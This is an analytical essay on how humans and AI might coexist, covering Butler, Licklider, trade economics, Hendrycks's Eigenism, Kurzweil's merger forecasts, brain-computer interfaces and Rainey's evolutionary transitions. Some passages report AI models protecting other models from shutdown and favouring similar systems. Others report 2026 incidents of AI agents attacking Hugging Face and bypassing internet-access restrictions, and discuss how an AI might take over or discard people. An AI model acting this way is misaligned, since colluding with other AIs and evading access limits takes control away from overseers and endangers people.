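In "Darwin Among the Machines", an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper collected in *Canterbury Pieces*, the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be better off for it. Machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and produce their young. "Our interests are inseparable from theirs", Butler concluded, but he added that machines would depend entirely on people only until they could reproduce by themselves. He then called, with some irony, for people to destroy every machine immediately.

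Two years later Butler wrote that it was a mistake to treat machines as separate beings. He now described them as extra limbs, and a person with tools as a "vertebrate machinate mammal". An umbrella was an organ for keeping dry, and a train was a foot that 500 people could own together. Butler noticed that this view, though it seems friendlier, divided people. Only a rich man could travel to England whenever he liked, so Butler thought that if machines counted as part of the body, rich and poor differed more in their bodies than the so-called races did.

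Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) took a darker view. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a history of ideas about evolving machines, shows that he had come to fear machines were living as parasites on people's preference for material comfort. In his view, people worked hard to make machines "breed better and better", while their own bodies might waste away from lack of use.

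Within nine years, Butler described the relationship between humans and machines as domestication, as bodily extension and as parasitism. Machines hadn't changed enough in that time to explain the shift. He had changed where he drew the line between a person and a machine, and whether he counted comfort as a gain. Writers still reach opposite conclusions about the same technology because they differ on these two points.

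The psychologist and computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider gave the idea its modern form in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He began with the fig tree, which can't reproduce without the insect that pollinates it. The insect in turn depends on the tree for food, because its larva feeds in the tree's ovary. Licklider wanted people and computers to work together almost as closely. People would set the goals, and computers would do the routine work that prepares the way for insights and decisions. He expected the pair to think much more effectively than a person could alone, once engineers had developed better computer memory and programming languages, and ways for many people to share one computer.

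Licklider's comparison to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it was slightly misleading. Both organisms have something to lose, but computers in 1960 did not, so what he called symbiosis was a close form of tool use. He conceded that machines alone might eventually do the best thinking, and called the partnership an interim that could last ten years or 500.

The division of labour that Gutoreva and colleagues recommend is much like the one Licklider proposed in 1960, which reflected what computers couldn't do at the time. If machines came to set goals and weigh evidence better than people, that division would last only if someone had a reason to keep it.

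### Trade between very unequal partners

Economists have a well-known argument that a much more capable partner can still gain from trade. It relies on *comparative advantage*, which depends on what each side gives up to make something, not on who makes it faster. Suppose a person and an AI with robots can both grow vegetables and do repairs, and both have all the land and materials they need.

| Output in one hour | Vegetables | Repairs |
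|---|---|---|
| Person | 4 kg | 1 |
| AI | 100 kg | 100 |

The AI is better at both growing vegetables and doing repairs. But in the time each takes to do one repair, the person could grow 4 kg of vegetables and the AI only 1 kg. Suppose she gives the AI 2 kg for each repair. In an eight-hour day she grows 32 kg, trades 8 kg for four repairs and keeps 24 kg. If she did the repairs herself, she would have only 16 kg. The AI spends 2.4 minutes on the repairs and gets vegetables that would have taken it 4.8 minutes to grow, so both sides gain.

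The same reasoning works however fast the AI becomes, as long as the two sides differ in how long one task takes them relative to the other. But the AI saves only 2.4 minutes here, and a system a thousand times faster would save a fraction of a second. If explaining the order, checking the vegetables and settling disputes took longer than the time saved, the AI would do better to grow its own.

A more serious problem is that wages can fall below what a person needs to live on. Suppose that many competing AI systems each cost $5 an hour to run and can supply vegetables for 5 cents a kilo and repairs for 5 cents each. If the person can grow four kilos of vegetables an hour, nobody would pay her more than 20 cents for that hour, or $1.60 a day. An hour's wages would buy as many vegetables as she could grow in that time, and four repairs instead of the one she could do herself. But if AI companies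 would pay $3 a day for the land and electricity that her room uses, she couldn't afford to live there and would be homeless, even though employers could still profit from hiring her at 19 cents an hour.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) cites economic models in which wages fall to the cost of the computing that replaces human work once AI can do every task. Earlier work on bargaining between humans and AI mostly compared peace with war. This paper instead compares a peaceful bargain with life before AI, because a deal can be better for people than fighting and still leave them worse off than they are now.

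Horses went through something similar. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from more than 25 million around 1920 to about three million in 1960. Tractors and lorries had reduced the value of horses' work until it no longer paid for their feed and stables, even though horses were no weaker and could still do some jobs. Most horses in rich countries today are kept because people enjoy riding them.

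People, unlike horses, can own land and vote, so the woman in the example might live off her property or an income from the government. But trade would then do very little to protect her. The trade argument also depends on both sides trading instead of taking what they want.

### Whether machines would go on needing people

Mutual dependence could offer stronger protection, because partners who can't survive without each other have a reason to keep each other alive. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) points out that AI systems depend on people and their institutions for data, energy and other resources. It calls for a "conditional mutualism" that laws and institutions keep in place, because mutualisms in nature are rarely stable by default. One partner can start to take most of the benefits or shift its burdens onto the other.

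Machines' dependence on human work protects people only while replacing them costs more than keeping them. Suppose that keeping people fed, housed and willing to work costs a group of machines 10 units a year, and that robots could do the same work for 2 units a year but would cost 100 to build. The robots would save 8 units a year and pay for themselves in 12.5 years. If better designs cut the building cost to 20, they would pay for themselves in 2.5 years. A system that plans far enough ahead might replace people even at the higher building cost.

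The machines might not have to pay for the robots themselves. Butler wrote that nothing would please people more than machines that could reproduce, and that people were already helping to bring this about. Companies are already under commercial pressure to automate, so people could spend decades removing the machines' need for them while seeing each step as progress.

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", rebel robots surround a factory, and the people inside realise that all they have to bargain with is the secret formula for making more robots. The robots kill everyone except one builder, and only then learn that the formula is gone and he can't recreate it. The robots depended on people, but this didn't protect the people, because the robots didn't know how much they needed them. Even if they had known, they would have had a reason to spare only the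 few who understood the formula. A superintelligence that needed 10,000 chip engineers would likewise not need the other eight billion people.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks tries to give AI a reason to protect people that would outlast their usefulness. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, argues that identity is a matter of degree. An AI's identity is a pattern of information, including its memories and skills, and other beings can carry parts of that pattern. A rational AI would therefore care about how each being fares in proportion to how much of the pattern it carries. It would try to maximise

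S_u = Σ c_u(i) · w(i)

Here w(i) is the wellbeing of being i, and c_u(i) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much of the AI's pattern u that being carries. Beings that carry the same piece of information split the credit for it, so general knowledge adds very little to c_u(i) and private memories add a lot.

Suppose an AI's pattern has 100 equal pieces, and it shares 20 of them only with Maria, who has worked with it for years. She gets half the credit for those 20, so her connectedness is 0.1 and the AI's own is 0.9. The AI has a reason of its own to look after her, though it would still prefer one unit of wellbeing for itself to eight for Maria. If it runs nine more copies of itself, the 20 pieces are shared among 11 carriers (ten AIs and Maria), and her connectedness drops to about 0.018.

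Hendrycks recognises part of this problem. He wants people's histories with their AIs to stay private, because a history stops being unique once a company absorbs it into a model that serves everyone. But copying an AI has the same effect, and one of his examples is an AI that runs a thousand copies of itself for a coding task. An AI that feared losing the memories it shared with Maria could protect them more easily by making backups than by protecting her.

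He gives two further reasons why partnership might last. If many AIs had close ties to particular people, an attack on humanity would also be an attack on part of those AIs, and they would resist it. An AI that abandoned weaker partners would also look untrustworthy to other AIs, all of which will one day be obsolete. The first reason is stronger, though it most protects people with close ties to powerful AIs. The second depends on AIs seeing people as partners of the same kind as themselves, since farmers who got rid of their horses didn't lose the trust of other farmers.

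This all assumes that AIs would come to care about connected wellbeing. Hendrycks predicts that highly capable ones would, and cites research in which models favoured systems that shared their traits and acted to protect other models from shutdown. Such behaviour could just as easily lead AIs to side with one another against people.

A stronger version of the mutual-dependence argument holds that partnership is the only stable arrangement that includes people. Owners who keep AI as a servant, or confine it to giving advice, would lose out to competitors who give it more freedom. If AI ruled, nothing would stop it from eventually discarding people. That leaves partnership, which people could secure by, for example, requiring several human-supervised systems to approve any use of weapons or large sums of money. But the same competition would threaten these safeguards. Partnership could be as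 unstable as the alternatives, in which case no arrangement that includes people would be stable.

People might not be in danger if AI stopped needing them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* cites an opposing view from Barnett, who argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. This seems right about slavery, since an AI would have no reason to enslave workers it didn't need. The argument is less reassuring about land and energy, which an AI might want whether or not it needed people.

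### Partnerships that people can leave

Hendrycks uses coral and algae as a model of partners that depend on each other instead of competing for dominance. But the coral can need the algae more than they need it. If the sea gets too warm, the coral loses its algae. Many of these algae can live in open water, but a coral that stays without them often starves. If machines could manage without people but not the other way around, people would be in the coral's position. They would have to accept whatever terms the machines offered, because leaving would harm only themselves.

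The ability to leave therefore also protects people who stay. If people can live tolerably without their AI partners, and the machines would lose something by their departure, people can refuse bad terms without ending the partnership. If they can't leave, they can keep good terms only through the machines' goodwill or an outside power that can enforce an agreement. Butler used a similar test in 1863, when he wrote that if people objected that they couldn't possibly destroy their machines, this proved their servitude had already begun.

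This conflicts with the mutual-dependence argument. Its supporters want humans and machines to be unable to do without each other, because they think this would make the partnership last. But people who can't leave have lost part of their agency, even if their partner can't leave either. People would be best off in a partnership that they could do without but machines could not. But this might be unfair to machines with interests of their own, and very capable machines would be unlikely to tolerate it for long. The fairest arrangement may be one that either side could leave without serious harm, even if it didn't last as long.

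Hendrycks's long-term plan shows how a stable partnership could still leave people with little freedom. He imagines communities that decide who gets extra years of life, or a return to life after death, according to each person's "standing", a record of how well they have served the shared good. He wants people who lose standing to be able to recover it. But whoever judged their standing would have enormous power over them, and anyone who wanted to go on living would have good reason to please the judges. On Pettit's definition, this would be domination unless people could challenge the judges and replace them.

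Leaving also takes skill. Gutoreva and colleagues warn that people who hand over their judgement without any structure may lose the ability to evaluate evidence, notice errors and reason for themselves, until taking it back becomes too difficult. They accept delegation itself, since people have relied on writing and other aids for thousands of years, but they want AI systems to justify their answers, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources. These measures would help a person decide whether to follow a particular piece of advice, but they wouldn't give a whole community the ability to leave.

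In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground, and a global Machine supplies everything they need. The Machine isn't hostile, but its repair system breaks down, and the people can no longer survive without it. In John W. Campbell's science-fiction story *The Machine* (1935), a thinking machine sees that the people it looks after have become helpless and have begun to treat it as a god. It leaves the planet so that they will have to learn to live without it.

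## Merging with machines as the next stage of evolution

Bargaining power and the ability to leave matter only while humans and machines are separate parties. Ray Kurzweil expects them to become one. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), updates an argument he made at length in 2005, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution creates ever more complex ways of storing and processing information, and it does so faster and faster.
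2. Technology continues that process.
3. People will take machine intelligence into their own bodies and brains.
4. The superintelligence that results will therefore be an extension of people and not a rival.

If this is right, nobody needs to ask whether machines will rule people or people will rule machines.

Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six stages. Physics and chemistry came first, followed by life, brains and human technology. In the fifth stage people merge with their machines, and in the sixth their intelligence spreads through the universe. He expects that by 2029 AI will pass a demanding Turing test, conversing by text so well that people can't tell it from a human. During the 2030s people would connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that does most of the abstract thinking, to computers in the cloud. By 2045 these connections would have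 extended their minds millions of times over.

He thinks evolution speeds up because each stage supplies tools for the next. Once animals had workable body plans, for instance, evolution could concentrate on their brains. In a talk on the website Edge, he calls technology "a continuation of biological evolution by other means".

### Coexistence instead of merger

Other writers who see AI as a stage of evolution don't expect humans to disappear into it. Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, thinks humans and machines could coexist, "neither merging nor dominating". He measures a system's complexity by the power flowing through each kilogram of it, which is at most 0.01 watts for stars and galaxies, up to about 10 for plants and animals, and about 50 for modern society. Because this figure has risen through many transitions, he sees a technological singularity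 as only one more.

This measure gives some odd results. A 2.2 kg laptop that uses 60 watts comes out at 27 watts per kilogram, close to a human brain, and Chaisson gives modern military jets about 10,000. By the same arithmetic, a half-kilogram hairdryer that uses 1,800 watts comes out at 3,600, which would make it far more complex than a person. Chaisson warns that he is measuring complexity and not intelligence, but that doesn't explain the hairdryer's high score, since a hairdryer isn't very complex.

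Smart (2026), president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, describes life as a stack of networks. Chemical and genetic networks came first, then cells, many-celled bodies, nervous systems, human culture and now AI. He finds it reassuring that older networks survive when new ones emerge, as people, for example, are still made of cells.

But a level of organisation can survive the loss of any particular species, as animal life survived the extinction of the trilobites. Smart himself writes that only life's networks have been immortal, not individuals or species. Chaisson says that evolution has few winners and mostly losers, and that new forms of complexity may eventually supplant humanity.

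Smart also expects a balance of power to protect people. Companies and governments would run large AI systems, while millions of personal AIs, each serving one person, would push back if a large system overreached. He thinks a corrupt company would probably have to change if 3.5% of people told their AIs to boycott it, a figure he takes from research on governments that faced peaceful mass movements. Those governments needed the cooperation that protesters withdrew. But Smart expects major AI companies to host many of the personal AIs, so a person might depend on a company to run the AI that is supposed to restrain that company.

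### Drawing a curve through history

The evidence that evolution as a whole is accelerating comes mostly from lists of milestones, such as the first cells, the first mammals, farming, printing and the computer. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the gaps between milestones shrink along a nearly straight line towards the present. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) asked whether such trends were only the result of drawing lines through arbitrarily chosen events.

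A list can produce that line even if nothing is accelerating. Suppose a historian knows more about recent events than old ones, and lists one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to ten years ago. The gaps are 900,000 years, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90, so events seem to be accelerating towards a climax about now. A historian who followed the same rule in 1500 would have found the same gaps and put the climax in 1500.

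Defenders of the curve reply that independent lists of milestones agree. Kurzweil plotted fifteen of them. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* adds one that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled independently, which fits a similar curve that becomes infinite around 2027. This is a good answer to the charge that Kurzweil picked milestones to suit himself, but every compiler lives in the present and may share the historian's bias. The paper also compares the curve to a formula that the physicist Heinz von Foerster published in 1960, which has world population becoming infinite in November 2026. But annual population growth has slowed from about 2% in the 1960s to less than 1%, and the total is a little over eight billion.

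The physicist Theodore Modis supplied some of the milestones that Kurzweil used, but he drew the opposite conclusion. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, argues that every real case of exponential growth is part of an S-curve, which flattens as it nears a ceiling. In the simplest S-curve, growth depends both on the amount already reached and on the room left:

dN/dt = k · N · (1 − N/M)

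Here N is the amount reached, M is the ceiling and k is a constant. While N is small, the part in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. An exponential curve that starts out identical to the S-curve compares with it like this:

| Exponential curve, as a share of the ceiling | S-curve at the same moment |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 1,000% | 91% |

The curves are hard to tell apart with data from only the top two rows. Modis argues the case at greater length in the chapter *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, where he limits his claim to this century.

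Kurzweil can reply that a new S-curve often begins as an old one flattens. Computing was getting cheaper long before the transistor, and he expects this to continue after transistors stop shrinking. By his figures, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote his latest book as it did in 2005, after adjusting for inflation, doubling roughly every 16 months. This trend is the best part of his case because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of milestones. But it covers only the price of computing, and merging computers with human minds requires much more than cheap computing.

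Modis points out in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that an exponential trend implied new milestones of cosmic importance in 2008, 2015 and 2018. He sees none, whereas his S-curve puts the next around 2033. This test depends on his judgement of what counts as a milestone. An enthusiast could nominate the smartphone for 2008 and the first GPT language model for 2018, and there is no rule for deciding whether either belongs on a list with the origin of life.

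### Joining brains to computers

Tucker's *The Singularity and Human Destiny* introduced a summary by Kurzweil and several replies, which *The Futurist* printed in 2006. Kurzweil predicted that by about 2030 microscopic robots would link people's neurons to machine intelligence. John Smart replied that human biology was too frail, slow and complex for anyone to improve it much within a reasonable time. He thought that by the time people could, they would have more interesting technology outside their bodies and might not want to.

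Existing brain implants use electrodes, and nobody has built Kurzweil's robots. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials. Its device has 1,024 electrodes, which pick up signals from the part of the brain that controls movement so that paralysed people can move a cursor or play computer games. Neuralink reported that its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, reached 8 bits per second in a test of cursor speed and accuracy, compared with about 10 for the company's engineers using a mouse.

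Implants can also turn attempted speech into text. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) describes a man with motor neurone disease who could converse at about 32 words a minute, with 97.5% of the words correct. People usually talk at around 150 words a minute. In *Inner Speech in Motor Cortex and Implications for Speech Neuroprostheses*, Kunz and colleagues (2025) decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. Such a device might pick up things the user meant to keep private, so they also tested a password that the user thinks of to switch it on.

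These devices can restore some of what people have lost to illness or injury, but they don't yet give anyone an ability that healthy people lack. They mostly carry information out of the brain. Cochlear implants, which more than a million people have received, send information inwards by stimulating the auditory nerve. They show that a brain can learn to use an artificial signal, although that signal is rougher than what a healthy ear supplies. Kurzweil's merger requires connecting the brain to extra layers of thought, which nobody knows how to do.

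A faster connection between brain and computer might not help much. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2025) estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information per second, even in fast typists and champion memorisers, while the senses take in about a billion. They argue that the limit is in the brain, not the fingers or tongue, so a computer connected directly to someone's thoughts would be idle most of the time. Other neuroscientists dispute the figure, which depends on what counts as information.

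### Teams of people and AI

Experiments in which people work with AI, without surgery, are the nearest thing to a test of whether combining humans and machines beats either alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the teams did worse than the better partner alone. Teams tended to beat the better partner when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI.

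That is a bad sign for mergers with a superintelligence, though most of the systems tested were much weaker than today's. Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) gave product-development problems to 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble and found that one person with AI did about as well as two people without it. The experiment didn't test AI alone, so it can't show how much the people using it still contributed.

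In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), Bean and colleagues compared people using AI models with the models alone. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. The models alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people without them. Users often left out details that the models needed, or missed the right answer when it appeared. Kurzweil might take this as an argument for a closer connection, since much of the trouble arose in the conversation between person and machine.

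METR found in early 2025 that experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. When some of them took part again, METR estimated in early 2026 that AI saved them about 18% of their time, although the uncertainty range still included no effect. The study may have missed the largest savings, because many developers held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI.

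### The part that stays at human speed

As machines get faster, the person can become the slowest part of the team. Suppose that a share f of the original working time stays at human speed, and that machines make the rest s times faster. Then

total speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

A project might take 100 hours, five of which a person must spend judging results and deciding what to do next. If machines do the other 95 hours of work 100 times faster, the project takes 5.95 hours, which is about 17 times faster overall. Even if they do that work instantly, the project still takes five hours, so machines can make it at most 20 times faster.

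| Share at human speed | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

If machines worked 1,000 times faster than people, a team that left 5% of a project to a person would take about 50 times as long as a rival that used machines for all of it. Owners who cared mainly about speed would have a strong reason to drop the person.

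Kurzweil would say the person can speed up too. If an implant cut the five hours to one, the limit would rise from 20 to 100. But if Zheng and Meister are right that thinking itself is slow, the implant would have to do some of the thinking. Kurzweil forecasts that by 2045 the artificial part of a mind will be millions of times larger than the biological part. It would then be hard to say what the original person still contributed, or whether she was still the same person.

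People could also set aims and leave the rest to machines. If a 100-hour project needed only six minutes of human instruction, it could be done up to 1,000 times faster. However, someone who spends six minutes on a project won't know much about how the machines carry it out or what they decided against. Smart advises people never to let a single AI make a critical decision for them, and to pause if two competing systems disagree. That is sensible, but pausing to think takes human time, which a faster rival would save.

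Speed doesn't decide every competition. A patient may prefer a doctor whom a court can hold responsible. A law could also require a human reviewer for every drug trial, so that no competitor could gain an advantage by going without one.

### Whether the superintelligence would be us

Kurzweil's dates cause a problem for his conclusion. He expects the AI that passes his Turing test in 2029 to far outperform the best humans in most fields, but he doesn't expect people to connect their brains to the cloud until the 2030s. For some years, people who hadn't merged would live alongside a separate and more capable AI. During that time the AI could take over, or people could gradually lose influence, and Kurzweil wrote in 2006 that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled".

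At the time, he thought engineers would base AI partly on a working copy of the human brain, so people should still regard it as human. He expected the main nanotechnology breakthroughs, which would allow detailed brain scans, around 2025, a few years before human-level AI. In the exchange that Tucker introduced, the nanotechnology expert J. Storrs Hall replied that AI would come first. Hall thought copying the brain would be the prudent way to give AI human values, but feared that developers would find a shortcut without that safeguard.

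Hall has been right about the order so far, since companies trained today's AI agents on human writing and feedback instead of brain scans. This training may give them some human values, but a product of human civilisation isn't necessarily human or safe, as nuclear weapons show.

Even after a complete merger with machines, some people could have power over others. If part of a woman's mind ran in a data centre, the data centre's owner could raise the price, change the software or cut her off. On Pettit's definition, the owner would dominate her if nothing prevented the owner from doing these things, and she would have more to lose than an employee with a bad boss.

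Something like a merger between a person and a machine has already happened. *How I Became Myself After Merging with a Computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) describes an Australian woman with severe epilepsy whose brain implant warned her of seizures. She came to feel that it was part of her. When the company that made it ran out of money, she had to have it removed, although she wanted to keep it.

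### Whether people have a choice

Chaisson asks whether people should halt the growth of machines and answers that it seems "we should not, indeed could not". Smart made a milder claim in 2006, that humans are "selective catalysts, not absolute controllers". If evolution drives the process whatever people want, there is little point in telling them to welcome it.

Richard Eckersley, a researcher on wellbeing, objected to Kurzweil in 2006 by asking who or what had ordained that humans would merge with machines, since neither biological evolution nor the public had. In his surveys, only a fifth to a quarter of young people believed in technical fixes of the kind Kurzweil champions, and about three-quarters thought science and technology were alienating people from one another and from nature.

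Kurzweil's theory is also hard to test. He claims in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) that even a crisis such as an asteroid strike eventually increases the order that evolution creates. If catastrophes count as progress, it is hard to think of an event that would count against the theory. A merger that followed a catastrophe might also come too late for most people.

Yet Kurzweil isn't a strict fatalist. He supports giving up a few dangerous technologies, such as machines that can copy themselves in the wild, and he warns that humanity may not survive if people handle the transition badly. His forecast makes more sense as a prediction of what people will choose, even though they could choose otherwise.

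The events of 2026 provide some evidence about whether people could refuse advanced AI. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies needed to pace themselves.

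OpenAI went further in late September, after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company would stop all other training of its most capable models, along with tests and other uses that involved tools. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

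A handful of executives can evidently stop this work when they decide to, which seems to contradict the claim that nobody could. But their competitors kept going. Google announced a new frontier model within days of OpenAI's latest pause, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down. President Trump said that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes". Anthropic had already weakened its promise in February, when it said it would no longer pause for lack of safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

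This looks more like a race than a law of nature. Each company can stop, but none wants to stop alone, and people can change the rules. Thirty years after the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, there is still no confirmed case of a cloned human baby, partly because many countries banned the attempt. However, human cloning never offered profits or military power on the scale of AI, so governments would find it much harder to agree on and enforce similar rules for AI. The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September is voluntary.

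### Who merges first, and who stays out

Kurzweil expects falling prices to spread the benefits widely, as happened with smartphones, but this could take years. If merging cost $1 million in 2035 and the whole price fell as fast as the price of computing, which by his figures halves every 16 months, it would not reach about $1,000 until 2048. Surgery and aftercare would probably get cheaper more slowly.

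For those 13 years, the people who merged first could use their greater abilities to earn more money, buy further upgrades and influence the rules on who else could have them. Butler worried in 1865 that machines gave the rich better bodies than the poor. Merging would give the rich better minds as well, and people who merged later might never catch up.

Other people might refuse to merge under any circumstances. When Eckersley questioned the whole project, Kurzweil replied that if Eckersley stuck to his philosophy, he wouldn't be around for very long to influence the debate, because he would miss the treatments that extend life. Kurzweil thus treats refusal as a personal choice with personal consequences. But if employers, universities and courts came to assume that everyone had merged, anyone who hadn't would find it hard to earn a living or argue a case, however long they lived.

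People could feel pressure to merge even if no government required it. Many of the developers METR studied were already reluctant to do some of their work without AI, though they stood to lose only time. People who refused to merge would need jobs, services and political rights that didn't depend on having an implant, and would rely on their merged neighbours to keep providing them. Without these, some people would merge only because they couldn't otherwise make a living, which would hardly be a choice.

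## Humans and AI as a single evolutionary individual

Some biologists consider a union in which humans and AI become one unit of evolution. Unlike a person's merger with a machine, which would change her own mind and body, this union wouldn't require an implant. Human cells already contain the result of a similar union. Perhaps two billion years ago, one microbe began living inside another, and the inner microbe's descendants are the mitochondria that now supply our cells with energy. Mitochondria can't reproduce outside a cell, and we couldn't live without them.

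Biologists call this kind of change an *evolutionary transition in individuality*. Entities that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger entity, and natural selection then acts on the larger entity as a unit. In earlier transitions, genes joined to form chromosomes, single cells formed animals and plants, and solitary insects formed colonies. If humans and AI made such a transition, the new unit would be a *composite*, meaning a person or an organisation together with its AI.

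### What a whole needs before selection can act on it

Humans and AI would need more than close cooperation to form a single evolutionary individual. Natural selection would have to act on human-AI composites themselves, and not only on their parts. This requires a population of composites that differ from one another, reproduce and have offspring that resemble them, with differences that affect how many offspring they leave.

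Honeybee colonies pass the test. They differ from one another and found new colonies, which resemble the old ones because the bees in them are close relatives. Manchester and Liverpool differ and compete, but cities fail the test because they don't produce new cities that resemble them.

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has done most to apply this idea to AI. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he distinguishes *fraternal* transitions, in which relatives join, from *egalitarian* transitions, in which unlike partners join. In a fraternal transition, such as cells staying together after dividing, the hard part to explain is how the group came to reproduce as a group. In an egalitarian transition, such as the union of the two microbes, each partner can already reproduce, so the hard part is heredity, because the offspring of both have to end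 up together in every generation. A union of humans and AI would be egalitarian because they aren't relatives, though the term doesn't imply that the partners end up as equals.

### Selection within groups and between them

Members of a group can often gain at the group's expense. In the early 1970s the population geneticist George Price worked out an equation that separates selection within groups, which can favor such members, from selection between groups.

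Rainey imagines a pond in which bacteria grow best at the surface, where there is plenty of oxygen. They can stay there only by clinging to reeds, around which they form mats, and a mat eventually gets too heavy and sinks. Suppose that some cells make a glue that helps their mat last, but that making it slows their own growth. Let z be 1 for a cell that makes glue and 0 for a cell that doesn't, and let w be the number of offspring a cell leaves. For mats of equal size,

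w̄ · Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z)]

Here w̄ is the average number of offspring per cell, and Δz̄ is the change in the glue-makers' share of all cells. W is a mat's average number of offspring per cell, and Z is its share of glue-makers. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities rise together and negative when one rises as the other falls. Cov(W, Z) measures whether mats with a larger share of glue-makers have more offspring per cell than other mats. E[Cov(w, z)] measures whether glue-makers have more offspring than other cells in the same mat, averaged over all mats. This form of the equation assumes that every cell's offspring are the same type as the cell.

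Two mats of ten cells show how the parts can conflict:

| | Glue-makers before | Offspring per glue-maker | Offspring per other cell | Glue-makers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mat A | 8 of 10 (80%) | 3 | 4 | 24 of 32 (75%) |
| Mat B | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1 | 2 | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| Both mats | 10 of 20 (50%) | | | 26 of 50 (52%) |

The glue-makers' share falls within each mat but rises overall, because the mat with more of them grows much faster. Selection between the mats contributes +0.21 and selection within them −0.16, for a total of 0.05. Dividing this by 2.5, the average number of offspring, gives a rise of 0.02, or two percentage points.

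The gain wouldn't last, because other cells would keep outcompeting the glue-makers inside every mat. But in Rainey's pond each mat grows from a single cell, so all its cells are alike apart from new mutations. No cell can then gain an advantage by letting its neighbours make the glue, and only competition between mats matters. Animals solve the problem in much the same way, by starting life as one fertilised egg.

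A human and an AI can't develop from the same cell, so a composite of the two would need another mechanism to stop either partner from gaining at the other's expense. No such mechanism yet exists between AI models and their users.

### Sixty wells of red and green bacteria

Rainey's mats cannot reproduce on their own. The reeds keep them apart, and when one sinks, cells drift over from another mat and start a new one in its place, which resembles the mat they came from. In effect, the pond gives the mats variation, reproduction and heredity, an arrangement Rainey calls *ecological scaffolding*. If selection between mats continues long enough, they may evolve ways of reproducing that no longer depend on the reeds.

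Rainey's colleagues tried a similar arrangement with unlike partners. They filled 60 wells of a plastic plate with equal numbers of two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Every 48 hours they picked 30 of the 60 communities, started two new communities from each with samples of about 100 cells, and discarded the rest.

In one version they picked the 30 communities at random. Green bacteria grow faster than red ones, and had taken over after 35 cycles, or 70 days. In the other they picked the 30 communities closest to an even mix, and mixed communities persisted to the end. Selection within the wells still favoured green, but selection between the wells was strong enough to offset it.

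At first, offspring communities resembled their parents only loosely. A sample of 100 cells from a perfectly even community will contain between 40 and 60 red cells about 19 times in 20, so chance alone gives many new communities a clearly uneven mix before green starts to outgrow red. Rainey explains how heredity could improve with an example in which only one in ten offspring communities closely resembles its parent, until a mutant red cell interacts with green cells in a way that raises this to half. Communities with the mutant would soon replace the others. In mathematical models that Rainey helped develop, communities evolved a way of correcting their own mix that kept working after the scaffolding had gone.

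The bacteria stayed mixed because the researchers kept choosing mixed communities, and the green bacteria would presumably have taken over if the researchers had stopped. The experiment shows that outside rules can make selection act on two unlike partners together, but not that the partners then become one individual. The researchers also had complete power over which communities survived.

### Children who inherit their parents' AI

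Rainey doubts that human societies could become evolutionary individuals the way beehives are. A government could in theory sort people into groups, forbid them to move or to have children with outsiders, and let successful groups split in two and replace those that failed. But it would have to enforce these rules forever, because people would gain by breaking them. The arrangement could sustain itself only if most people gave up having children and worked for the few who had them, as worker bees do. Rainey calls that prospect "truly horrific" from the standpoint of people today.

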